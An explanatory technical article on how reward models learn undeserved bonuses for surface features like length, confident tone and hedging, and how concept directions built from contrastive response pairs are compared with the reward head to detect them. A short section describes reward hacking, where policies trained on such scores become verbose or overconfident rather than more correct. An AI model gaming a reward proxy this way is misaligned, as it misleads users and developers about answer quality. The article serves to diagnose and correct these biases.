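# Concept directions for detecting surface features that reward models favour

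## What is a reward model, and how does it come to reward surface features?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Companies that build chatbots train it on records of which responses people (or other AI systems) preferred. They then use its scores to train a second network, the language model that writes the responses, to produce high-scoring responses more often. Researchers call this second network the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

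People tend to prefer thorough, self-assured answers, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to give higher scores for length, headings or a confident tone, whether or not the answer is right. These are surface features, properties of a response's wording or layout that can change without affecting its correctness. Training a policy to maximise the scores pushes it towards any surface feature that raises them, so developers have reason to look for undeserved rewards before training the policy.

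Researchers can look in a reward model's internal activity for the surface features it favours. They collect responses that have a feature and responses that lack it, average the difference in the network's internal numbers between the two sets, and measure how far that average points in the direction that the network converts into reward. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) implements this method in a software library for examining the internals of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) builds directions of the same kind for length and for expressions of doubt, and removes them from five reward models.

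### From choices to scores

Preference data come from annotators who see one prompt with two responses and pick the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains the mechanism. The other is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, which is more accurate but also slightly longer and more confident in tone. The dataset includes this choice but not the reason for it.

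To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the score. The Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of the annotator's choice depend on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

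A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. When annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, developers usually discard the rating and keep only which response won.

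The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that differences in reward predict preferences, but the absolute value can't be read as the probability that the answer is correct.

### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point, so the quantity to maximise is

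$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the copy it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

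$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Because the optimal policy depends exponentially on reward, a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the starting policy, but one scores 0.5 higher because of its confident tone. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy writes the confident one $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as often. Real training runs only approach this optimum, but they push the policy in the same direction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. The usual benchmark for reward models, accuracy at picking the preferred response, does not measure the size of a bonus.

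Best-of-N selection uses the score without any further training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score:

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j)$$

If a reward model would otherwise score sixteen drafts equally and half of them sound assertive, even a tiny bonus for assertiveness means the user sees an assertive draft. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring drafts, which is called rejection sampling.

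Learned scalar scores are no longer the only kind of reward. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the answer, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. Open-ended conversation has no answer key, so according to Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, current practice uses learned reward models for conversation and checkers for reasoning tasks, and production systems often combine the two. Their experiments suggest why learned models are still used. When they trained a small language model on a set of general questions, replacing an answer checker with a scalar reward model raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, from 35.1% to 47.8%. A run on chat prompts with the same reward model reached 61.2%. Another language model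 judged the benchmark, so some of that gain may come from preferences that the judge and the reward model share. On a second benchmark, though, the chat-trained model still scored higher than one trained with a mathematics checker after a correction for length and formatting.

A third option is a language-model judge, which compares or grades responses in writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, describes one for tasks that no program can check. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes the reward depend heavily on the judge's quality. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another model, describes a combination of rules, learned outcome models and language-model judges. It considers the learned models efficient and low in noise but easier to exploit through superficial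 patterns, and the judges more robust but noisier. Scalar reward models thus remain in use mostly where there is no answer key to show that a response was scored too highly. Among them, the Bradley–Terry formulation still "dominates current practice", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*.

### Where the number comes from

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the two models Nadaf examined, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

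Information in these networks flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the last token is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole response, and the score comes from there. An ordinary language model would convert that activation into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a much simpler final step, the reward head:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the final activation at the last token, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. (Some reward models have several heads and so no single $w$.) Because $h$ is a sum of contributions, the score is one too. If $h_0$ is the activation before the first layer and $c_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds, then

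$$r = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} w \cdot c_\ell + b$$

Nadaf builds the whole library on this identity, treating the rescaling step that most networks apply just before the head as part of $w$.

Lists of numbers are easier to think about as arrows, or vectors. The list (3, 4) is an arrow on a sheet of paper that runs from the centre to a point three units right and four up. Its length is 5, and its direction is where it points, regardless of length. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how far their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. If $w$ is the arrow (3, 4), moving $h$ one unit to the right raises the score by 3, which is the length of $w$ (5) times the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the step (0.6). A one-unit step along $w$ raises the score by 5, more than any other step of that size,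 and a step at right angles to $w$ leaves it unchanged. The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 numbers. The reward direction is $w$ viewed as an arrow.

### How a surface feature gets in

Putting the formula for the reward head into the loss shows the route. The constant cancels, and the gap between two scores becomes $w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$, where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the final activations for the chosen and rejected responses. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which changes every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. For $w$, the change after each pair is proportional to

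$$\big(1 - \sigma(\text{gap})\big)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

The first factor is large when the network ranks the pair wrongly or is close to undecided. The second is the entire difference between the two activations, which includes whatever the network encodes about length, tone and layout as well as accuracy. Over thousands of pairs, a feature that is more common among winners accumulates in $w$, while one that is equally common among winners and losers tends to cancel out.

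The same loss also changes the layers below the head, pushing the activations of chosen responses along $w$. This can be the larger effect. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning existing reward models barely changed the head, so almost all of the learning must have been in the activations.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the longer response wins 65 of every 100 pairs. A network that ignored everything except length and scored the longer response 0.62 higher would reduce its average loss from 0.693 to 0.647. Judging the content properly would reduce the loss much further, but content is hard to judge, and as long as the network's estimate of quality is imperfect, length will usually add some information about which response won.

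In real preference data, chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model evaluators on multilingual answers, both groups slightly favoured the longer of two answers, humans a little more than models. The tendency weakened once the difference passed 100 words, possibly because very long answers contained gibberish, which suggests the evaluators did not value length for its own sake. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a similar tendency in a reward model trained on a public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, whose scores for 4,000 responses rose strongly with length.

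That correlation alone doesn't show how much length itself raised the scores, because the longer responses may have been better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves the question open because people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail.

More data of the same kind would not separate quality from length. Suppose the score were $a$ times quality plus $c$ times length, and the better response in every pair was also longer, with equal differences in quality and length. The loss would then depend only on the sum $a + c$, so a network that scored only quality and one that scored only length would fit the data equally well, however many pairs there were. Actual data are less extreme, but Lamparth and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that many different reward functions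 explain the same preferences and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to the label, which records which response was preferred but not which qualities decided the choice or how much each counted.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if, once the prompt and the other features under study are fixed, the true quality of the response does not depend on it on average. Length often doesn't meet this definition, because longer responses tend to contain more of the detail that people want. The right weight for length is therefore not obviously zero, and developers who try to reduce a reward model's preference for it can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, penalised it instead,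 and even scored some concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones.

### Reward hacking

An undeserved bonus for a surface feature does limited harm while the reward model only ranks responses that were written without reference to its scores. The harm can grow once a policy is trained to raise the score, because writing longer or more confident responses may be an easier way to do that than getting more answers right. The result is reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for quality leads to poor performance on the measure people cared about. This requires no intent, because the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable regardless of what earned the score. Policies trained this way commonly become verbose.

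### Why look inside

An obvious way to check whether a reward model gives an undeserved bonus for sounding confident is to add "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to a few hundred questions, then compare each answer's scores with and without the hedge. Fein and colleagues ran this test on five reward models, and all five tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. Such tests are easy to run and don't require a theory of what happens inside the network.

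Measuring activations supplements tests that compare the scores of altered responses. It starts from the same kind of altered responses, and at the last layer the average score gap is exactly $w$ multiplied by the average difference in activations, so the two approaches must agree on the size of the gap. Activations also show how the gap arises. A gap of 2 points can come from a small change in activation along the reward direction or from a large change mostly perpendicular to it. Similarly, the angle between the directions for confidence and verbosity is evidence about whether the network rewards them separately or represents them as partly the same feature, which their score gaps alone can't distinguish.

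Developers can also use a direction to correct the reward model's scores. Fein and colleagues subtract it from the activation during scoring, which requires no retraining of the reward model and no change to the algorithm that trains the policy. The corrected scores can be used for best-of-N selection and data filtering as well as for training the policy. Unlike a conventional length penalty, this method doesn't require anyone to specify how reward depends on length.

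Reward models are in some respects easier to inspect than ordinary language models. Nadaf points out that there is one number to explain instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens, that $w$ is fixed in advance, and that preference pairs provide ready-made comparisons. But only the last step, from $h$ to the score, is simple arithmetic. The computation that produces $h$ is nonlinear, and when Nadaf swapped the activity of individual components between preferred and rejected responses, the size of a component's contribution to the score did not predict how much the swap would change the score.

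## How is a direction for a concept built from pairs of responses?

A concept direction is the average change in a reward model's activation when a response gains one named feature, such as a confident tone. Researchers build it from contrastive pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt that differ in that feature and, ideally, in nothing else. They subtract the activation for the response without the feature from the activation for the response with it, then average the differences across pairs. This requires no training, so most of the judgement goes into writing the pairs.

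### The recipe

To build a direction for confidence, for example, a researcher writes two responses to each prompt, one that sounds sure (the positive) and one that sounds hesitant (the negative), then runs the reward model on the prompt with each response in turn. The researcher keeps the activation at the last token of each run, because the reward head computes the score from that position. Nadaf's library pads shorter texts with filler tokens so that it can process several at once, so it has to find where each response ends before it reads the activation.

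The researcher must also choose a layer. The library stores the residual stream after every layer and uses the last one by default, and Fein and colleagues also use the final layer. Only a rescaling step and the reward head come after the final layer, so a direction found there relates directly to the score. A direction from an earlier layer describes an intermediate state that later layers still transform.

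Write $h_p^{+}$ and $h_p^{-}$ for the two activations from pair $p$, and $n$ for the number of pairs. The researcher subtracts within each pair, averages the differences, and divides the average by its own length:

$$\delta_p = h_p^{+} - h_p^{-}, \qquad \bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\delta_p, \qquad v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of an arrow, and $v$ is the concept direction. The library also reports the separability, $\lVert\bar\delta\rVert$, which is the length of the average before scaling. Fein and colleagues average the positives and negatives separately, then subtract one average from the other. This gives the same $v$ if every prompt supplies one response to each side.

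Suppose a toy network has only three numbers per activation, and three confidence pairs give the differences (3, 1, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, −2). Their mean is (2, 1, 0). The separability is the length of this mean, $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.236$. Dividing the mean by its length gives the concept direction, approximately (0.894, 0.447, 0).

Pairs that contrast extreme confidence with extreme doubt will produce a longer average vector than pairs with a mild contrast, even if both vectors point the same way. Scaling every average to length one removes this difference. One unit of confidence and one unit of verbosity are then steps of the same size through the network's activations, though they are not equal amounts of confidence and verbosity in any everyday sense.

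Separability depends on both the lengths of the differences and how closely their directions agree. The three differences in the example have lengths of 3.16, 2.45 and 3.00, about 2.87 on average, but the mean difference has a length of only 2.24 because they point in somewhat different directions. Separability can therefore be low because the network barely responds to the feature, or because it responds strongly but differently on each prompt.

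The name "separability" is also a little misleading, because it does not measure how well the direction separates individual responses. That depends on how much responses vary along the direction for other reasons. A gap of 2 is ample if they otherwise vary by 0.1, but nearly useless if they vary by 50. Raw separability also isn't comparable between models or layers whose activations differ in typical size. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) account for these size differences in their experiments by multiplying a unit-length direction by the average length of an activation at the relevant layer.

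### Where the recipe comes from

Nadaf takes the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper about monitoring and controlling character traits in language models. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues prompted a model in contrasting ways, took the mean difference in activations between the resulting responses, and showed that this vector was enough to steer the model's behaviour.

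Earlier work steered language models by adding a fixed vector to their activations. Miao and Ungar trace this idea to Turner and colleagues, who posted a paper on "activation engineering" in 2023, and to Rimsky and colleagues, who applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 in 2024. Fein and colleagues credit the mean difference to *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), in which Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent true and false statements.

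A reward model doesn't generate text, so a researcher applying the method to one has to get both responses from another source. With a language model, the researcher can prompt the model itself to write a confident response and then a hesitant one.

### What the pairs look like

For verbosity, Fein and colleagues started from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems whose answers a program can check. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. They then asked the same model to make the correct solution wordier, which raised the average length from 171 words to 477. The direction comes from the verbose correct solution minus the concise correct one for the same problem. Both are right and the same model wrote both, so neither correctness nor the author's general style should contribute much to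 the difference. They use the incorrect solution only to test whether verbosity changes which answers the reward model prefers.

The pairs for uncertainty are simpler. The positive response is "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by an answer, and the negative is "The answer is" followed by the same answer. Both responses end in the same words, so any difference between their last activations must come from what the network carried forward from earlier in the response. The direction points towards uncertainty because the hedged response is the positive one. Swapping the two responses would make it point the opposite way, towards directness, without changing its length.

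Nadaf's library includes pairs for six concepts: confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness. The paper names the concepts but doesn't print the pairs, and it recommends that users supply their own. "Agreement" could mean endorsing a user's correct claim or going along with a false one, and a developer would want a reward model to treat these very differently. Helpfulness is something a reward model is supposed to reward, not a surface feature, so it is a useful comparison for the others. The directions for confidence and hedging would be exact opposites if one set of pairs were the other with its sides swapped, but they need not be if someone wrote the two sets separately.

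Language models can also write the pairs. Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an average of 50 pairs for each of eleven concepts, including confidence, formatting, repetition, sycophancy and factuality. They applied the same method to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of the reward models that Nadaf examined. Extracting all the activations for the project, including tens of thousands from preference datasets, cost under $15 in rented computing.

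The calculation doesn't use the concept's name, so two differently named concepts can have nearly the same direction. In the eleven-concept set, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. The reward model may represent the two ideas similarly, or Claude may have written similar text for both. The directions alone can't distinguish these explanations. Who writes the pairs matters a great deal for some concepts, as a later section describes.

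### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

A single pair of responses doesn't isolate a concept well. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), a paper on reading language models' internals through differences between inputs, warns that two items rarely differ along only one axis, and recommends averaging over several contrasts that share the intended axis.

To see why this helps, split the difference for each pair into three parts:

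$$\delta_p = f + u + e_p$$

Here $f$ is the effect of the feature itself, $u$ is the effect of anything else that consistently distinguishes the positives from the negatives, and $e_p$ is whatever is peculiar to pair $p$. Averaging gives

$$\bar\delta = f + u + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} e_p$$

If the peculiarities are unrelated and have no overall tendency, the length of the last term shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. When each peculiarity has length 10, that length is about 5.8 with three pairs and 1.4 with fifty. For the same reason, separability does not fall to zero when there is no effect. Three random differences, each of length 10, would typically have a separability of nearly 6, so a separability figure is hard to interpret without the number of pairs.

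Averaging over more pairs makes $u$ more precise, but it doesn't remove an unwanted difference that appears in every pair. In the toy example, the third number changed by 0, 2 and −2, so the changes averaged to zero, but the second number rose by exactly 1 in every pair and stayed in the average. If the second number tracked length, and the confident response was slightly longer in every pair, the true confidence direction would be (1, 0, 0) and the calculated direction would be 27 degrees away from it.

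Fein and colleagues' hedging template has this kind of flaw, since the hedged answer is always seven words longer than the plain one and always in the first person. Seven words is a small difference compared with the 300 that separate their verbose and concise solutions, but the plain answer is itself only a few words long. The resulting direction represents the effect of one particular hedging phrase, including its length and grammar, and a researcher needs other phrasings of doubt to find out how much of that effect comes from doubt in general.

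Comparing responses to the same prompt removes differences that come from the prompt itself. Miao and Ungar built a direction for the confidence that a language model states in words. They put each question to the model under eleven framings that asked for different levels of confidence, and grouped the results by the confidence the model stated. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for stated confidence below 25% from the average for stated confidence above 75%, then averaged these differences over questions. Both averages in each subtraction come from the same question, so its topic and difficulty cancel. If they had compared confident answers to some questions with hesitant answers to others, the direction could have largely reflected which questions were easy.

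Miao and Ungar list prompt framing among the things this design controls for. That is harder to accept, because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, where two versions of a question differ only in their framing. The direction must therefore include the wording of the framings. A direction can contain other things and still change the behaviour it was named after. In one experiment, adding this direction to the activations of the language model Mistral-7B raised the model's average stated confidence on maths questions from 65% to 99%.

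An unwanted difference can also come from the code that formats the responses. Eldagla and colleagues compared their own method with an existing one for learning individual users' preferences, and found a bug in the existing method's released code. The code stored preferred responses as ordinary text and rejected ones as a list, so every rejected response reached the reward model with stray brackets and quotation marks. The existing method identified preferred responses with about 98% accuracy before Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides identically, and about 59% afterwards. That method fits its directions by training instead of averaging, but averaging would also have kept the formatting difference, because it was the same in every pair. The bug made the method look more accurate, so a clean separation between positives and negatives is not evidence that the pairs isolate the intended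 feature.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) shows that an unwanted feature can dominate a direction. Lu took mean differences between correct and incorrect answers in four language models, using maths problems and questions about film actors. The models usually judged their own answers accurately, so the correct answers also tended to be ones the model endorsed. Lu then compared right answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction for correctness should rank the right answers higher. In all eight tests that built the direction on one subject and applied it to the other, it ranked the wrong answer higher in 57% to 87% of comparisons, so it mostly followed the model's opinion. Lu tested language models and deliberately selected answers they confidently misjudged, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary responses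 or to reward models. However, averaging can bring a second property into a reward model's direction in the same way.

One remedy is to vary the unwanted feature on purpose. For confidence and length, a researcher would write four responses to each prompt and average the confidence difference over both lengths:

$$\bar\delta_{\text{confidence}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\mu_{\text{sure, long}} - \mu_{\text{hesitant, long}}\big) + \big(\mu_{\text{sure, short}} - \mu_{\text{hesitant, short}}\big)\Big]$$

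where each $\mu$ is the mean activation for one type of response. Any constant effect of length cancels, because long and short responses appear equally on both sides. Lu used this design to separate correctness from self-judgement, with a sobering result. The self-judgement direction carried over from one subject to the other in all eight tests, but the correctness direction did not: it ranked the correct answer higher in only 17% to 44% of the comparisons where the two properties conflicted. Balancing the responses removes a known confound from the average, but it doesn't guarantee that what remains is a single direction that works on new material. It also works only for features that the researcher thought to vary.

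### Mean difference or trained classifier?

The obvious alternative is to train a linear classifier, often called a linear probe. It learns a list of weights that, when multiplied by an activation, best predicts whether the response has the feature. Those weights are also a direction, but generally not the same one, because the classifier takes into account how much each number varies within the two groups. In the simplest textbook case, where both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best direction for telling them apart is

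$$v_{\text{classifier}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\bar\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary within a group and how they vary together. The two methods agree when the spread is equal in every direction.

In the toy example, the mean difference is (2, 1, 0). Suppose that among responses of equal confidence, the first number has a standard deviation of 10, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the numbers vary independently. The formula then divides 2 by 100 and 1 by 0.25, giving (0.02, 4, 0). The classifier gives almost no weight to the first number, despite its larger mean difference, because it varies too much to be a reliable sign of confidence.

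Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared the two approaches on 500 concepts, using activations from two layers in each of two Gemma-2 language models. For each concept they used 144 training examples, half of which contained it. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The mean difference averaged 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, which is not a statistically significant difference. These two methods tied for best with a third that Wu and colleagues introduced, although Fein and colleagues cite the benchmark as having found the mean difference to be the strongest method for detecting concepts. At the deepest layer tested, which is the closest to where a reward model's score comes from, the probe scored higher than the mean difference, 0.942 to 0.921.

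The benchmark is an easy test for both. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the examples that contained a concept. For the training examples without it, they used the responses of the Gemma model under study to separately chosen instructions. The two sets therefore differed in author and subject as well as in the concept. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, reached 0.914. Many of the concepts were also closer to particular words or topics than to a manner of writing, so a tie on this benchmark is weak evidence about subtler features such as tone.

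The methods differed more when Wu and colleagues used the directions to steer the models' writing. Another language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept while remaining fluent and following the instruction. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the linear probe 0.098. Both scores are low (asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894), but the gap between them fits the toy example. A direction that is good for recognising a feature may not be the direction in which the activation moves when the feature appears.

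The mean difference matters for a reward model because multiplying it by the reward head's weights gives the average score gap between the two sides of the pairs, provided the activations are taken after the final rescaling step. Nadaf's library reads them before that step, which rescales each response by a different amount, so the product does not exactly equal the gap. A classifier's direction has no such relation to the score, and could discard a change in activation that is noisy but accounts for most of the reward.

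## How is a concept direction compared with the reward direction?

Researchers compare a concept direction with the reward direction by taking the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the concept's reward alignment. If $v$ is the concept direction, which already has length one, and $w$ holds the weights of the reward head, then

$$\text{reward alignment} = \cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

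The value is positive if moving the activation along the concept direction raises the score, and negative if it lowers the score.

The toy network from the previous section had the concept direction (0.894, 0.447, 0). Suppose its reward head has the weights (1, 2, 2), whose length is 3. The dot product $v \cdot w$ is 1.789, and dividing by 3 gives a reward alignment of 0.596.

Real reward models usually give smaller cosines. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. The square of the cosine, 0.09, is the share of the concept direction's squared length that lies along $w$. The other 91% is at right angles to $w$ and doesn't affect the score. Even so, 0.3 is far larger than the cosine between two unrelated directions would normally be in a network with 4,096 numbers per token.

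### The cosine and the score gap

With a linear head, the score gap for pair $p$ is $w \cdot \delta_p$. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\big(r_p^{+} - r_p^{-}\big) = w \cdot \bar\delta = \lVert w \rVert \times \lVert \bar\delta \rVert \times \cos(v, w)$$

The mean score gap is therefore the length of $w$ times the separability times the reward alignment. In the toy example, the activation differences were (3, 1, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 1, −2), so the three score gaps are 5, 7 and 0. Their mean is 4, which equals 3 × 2.236 × 0.596.

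The left side of this identity is the result of an ordinary A/B test: a researcher scores both versions of each response and averages the differences. At the last layer, reward alignment is this average difference divided by the lengths of the two vectors. The two quantities therefore always have the same sign, so reward alignment cannot reveal an average preference that isn't already visible in the scores on the same pairs.

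Dividing by the lengths removes the units. Nadaf also examined ArmoRM, a reward model with a more complicated head, whose scores are on a very different scale from Skywork's. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses was between 4.5 and 9.4 points on Skywork, depending on the type of pair, and between 0.02 and 0.10 on ArmoRM. A gap of 0.05 would therefore be typical on ArmoRM but negligible on Skywork. The cosine also doesn't change if someone exaggerates the contrast in every pair, as long as the average difference gets longer without changing direction.

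The price is that the cosine no longer shows how much reward is at stake. Here are three made-up features in the toy network:

| Feature | Average difference | Separability | Reward alignment | Mean score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 0.596 | 4 |
| Politeness | (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.9 |
| Length | (20, 0, 0) | 20.00 | 0.333 | 20 |

Politeness has the highest possible cosine with the reward direction but raises a response's score by less than a point, whereas length has the lowest cosine and raises the score the most. A policy in training responds to differences in score, so a developer who ranked these features by cosine would investigate them in the wrong order. Any report of results should therefore include the separability and the mean gap alongside the cosine.

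The cosine also doesn't show how much the effect varies between pairs. Confidence raised the score by 5 and 7 points on two prompts and by 0 on the third, so the mean of 4 has a standard error of about 2.1. A researcher can calculate this error directly from the score gaps, but has to recompute the cosine on resampled sets of pairs to get a comparable margin of error.

Using few pairs also tends to shrink the cosine. Averaging doesn't fully remove the differences specific to each pair, and with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of what remains is at right angles to $w$. This remainder lengthens the average difference without changing the expected score gap. For example, if the true effect has length 5 and the differences specific to each pair have length 10, three pairs give a typical separability of 7.6 and a cosine about 65% of its true size. With fifty pairs, the cosine is about 96%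 of its true size. Concepts with different numbers of pairs are therefore hard to compare fairly.

### The cosine depends on the coordinates

Suppose we double the first number in every activation of the toy network and halve the first weight to compensate. Every response keeps the same score. The average difference is now (4, 1, 0) and the weights are (0.5, 2, 2), so the mean gap is still 4. But the lengths of the two arrows change to 4.12 and 2.87, and the cosine falls from 0.596 to 0.338.

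The cosine rises to 0.9999 under another edit, in which the engineer doubles the second number, multiplies the third by 100 and adjusts the weights to match. For any invertible matrix $D$, replacing $h$ by $Dh$ and $w$ by $(D^{-1})^{\top}w$ leaves all scores unchanged. A suitable $D$ can move a positive cosine anywhere between 0 and 1, but no $D$ can change its sign, because the mean gap stays the same and lengths are always positive.

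*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) described this problem in recommender systems, which represent each user and each item as a list of numbers and predict a user's interest from the product of the two lists. With one common training objective, rescaling the numbers changed the cosines between items but left all predictions the same. One such rescaling made every item similar only to itself. Rotating the coordinates did not change the cosines.

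In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) tested the effect on two small trained image classifiers. Cain transformed the activations in the layer before the output and adjusted the output weights to compensate. All predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other.

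Reward alignment is more sensitive to the choice of coordinates than the cosines in those experiments, because it compares two different kinds of object. A concept direction is a step from one activation to another, while the reward direction is a set of weights for computing a reward from an activation. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, but doubling a coordinate doubles that entry of the concept direction and halves that entry of the reward direction, to keep the reward unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule can convert one kind into the other consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates. A cosine between them therefore makes sense only with a chosen way to measure lengths and angles. The mean gap, $w \cdot \bar\delta$, needs no such choice, which is another reason to report it.

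*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues, in reply to Steck and colleagues, that the problem comes from training objectives that leave angles unconstrained, and that vectors can no longer be rescaled when training keeps them all at length one. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on $w$ and $h$ only through their product, so by itself it leaves the angles free. However, most reward models contain a step that fixes the length of the activation.

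### The final normalisation layer

Just before the reward head, a Llama-based reward model divides the activation by its typical size and then multiplies each number by a learned gain:

$$r = w \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{h}{\rho(h)}\right) + b, \qquad \rho(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the list of gains, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $d$ is the number of entries. Nadaf's library reads activations before this step, so its cosine leaves out both the gains and the division.

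The gains affect the score only through their products with the weights, so a researcher can include them by replacing $w$ with $\gamma \odot w$. Skipping this step can give the wrong sign. Suppose the average difference before normalisation is (3, −1, 0), the weights are (1, 2, 2) and all the gains are 1. The dot product of the difference and the weights is 1. Doubling the first gain and halving the first weight changes no scores, but the dot product with the new weights alone is −0.5.

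Including the gains also removes most of the coordinate problem. Stretching one coordinate of the activation would now change $\rho(h)$ by a different factor for each response, which would change the scores. Rotating all the coordinates together, or rescaling them by the same factor, still leaves the scores unchanged, but neither affects a cosine. The toy example therefore overstates how arbitrary the cosine is in a model of this type, if the researcher takes the activations before normalisation and multiplies the weights by the gains.

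The division in normalisation is harder to deal with because the divisor differs from response to response. The activations (1, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) differ by (1, 2, 2), which lies along the toy reward direction, so the cosine is 1. But normalisation turns both activations into the same list, so the two responses get the same score. When a feature mainly makes activations longer or shorter, the cosine before normalisation will overstate its effect. A simple check is to compare the score gap that the identity predicts with the actual gap.

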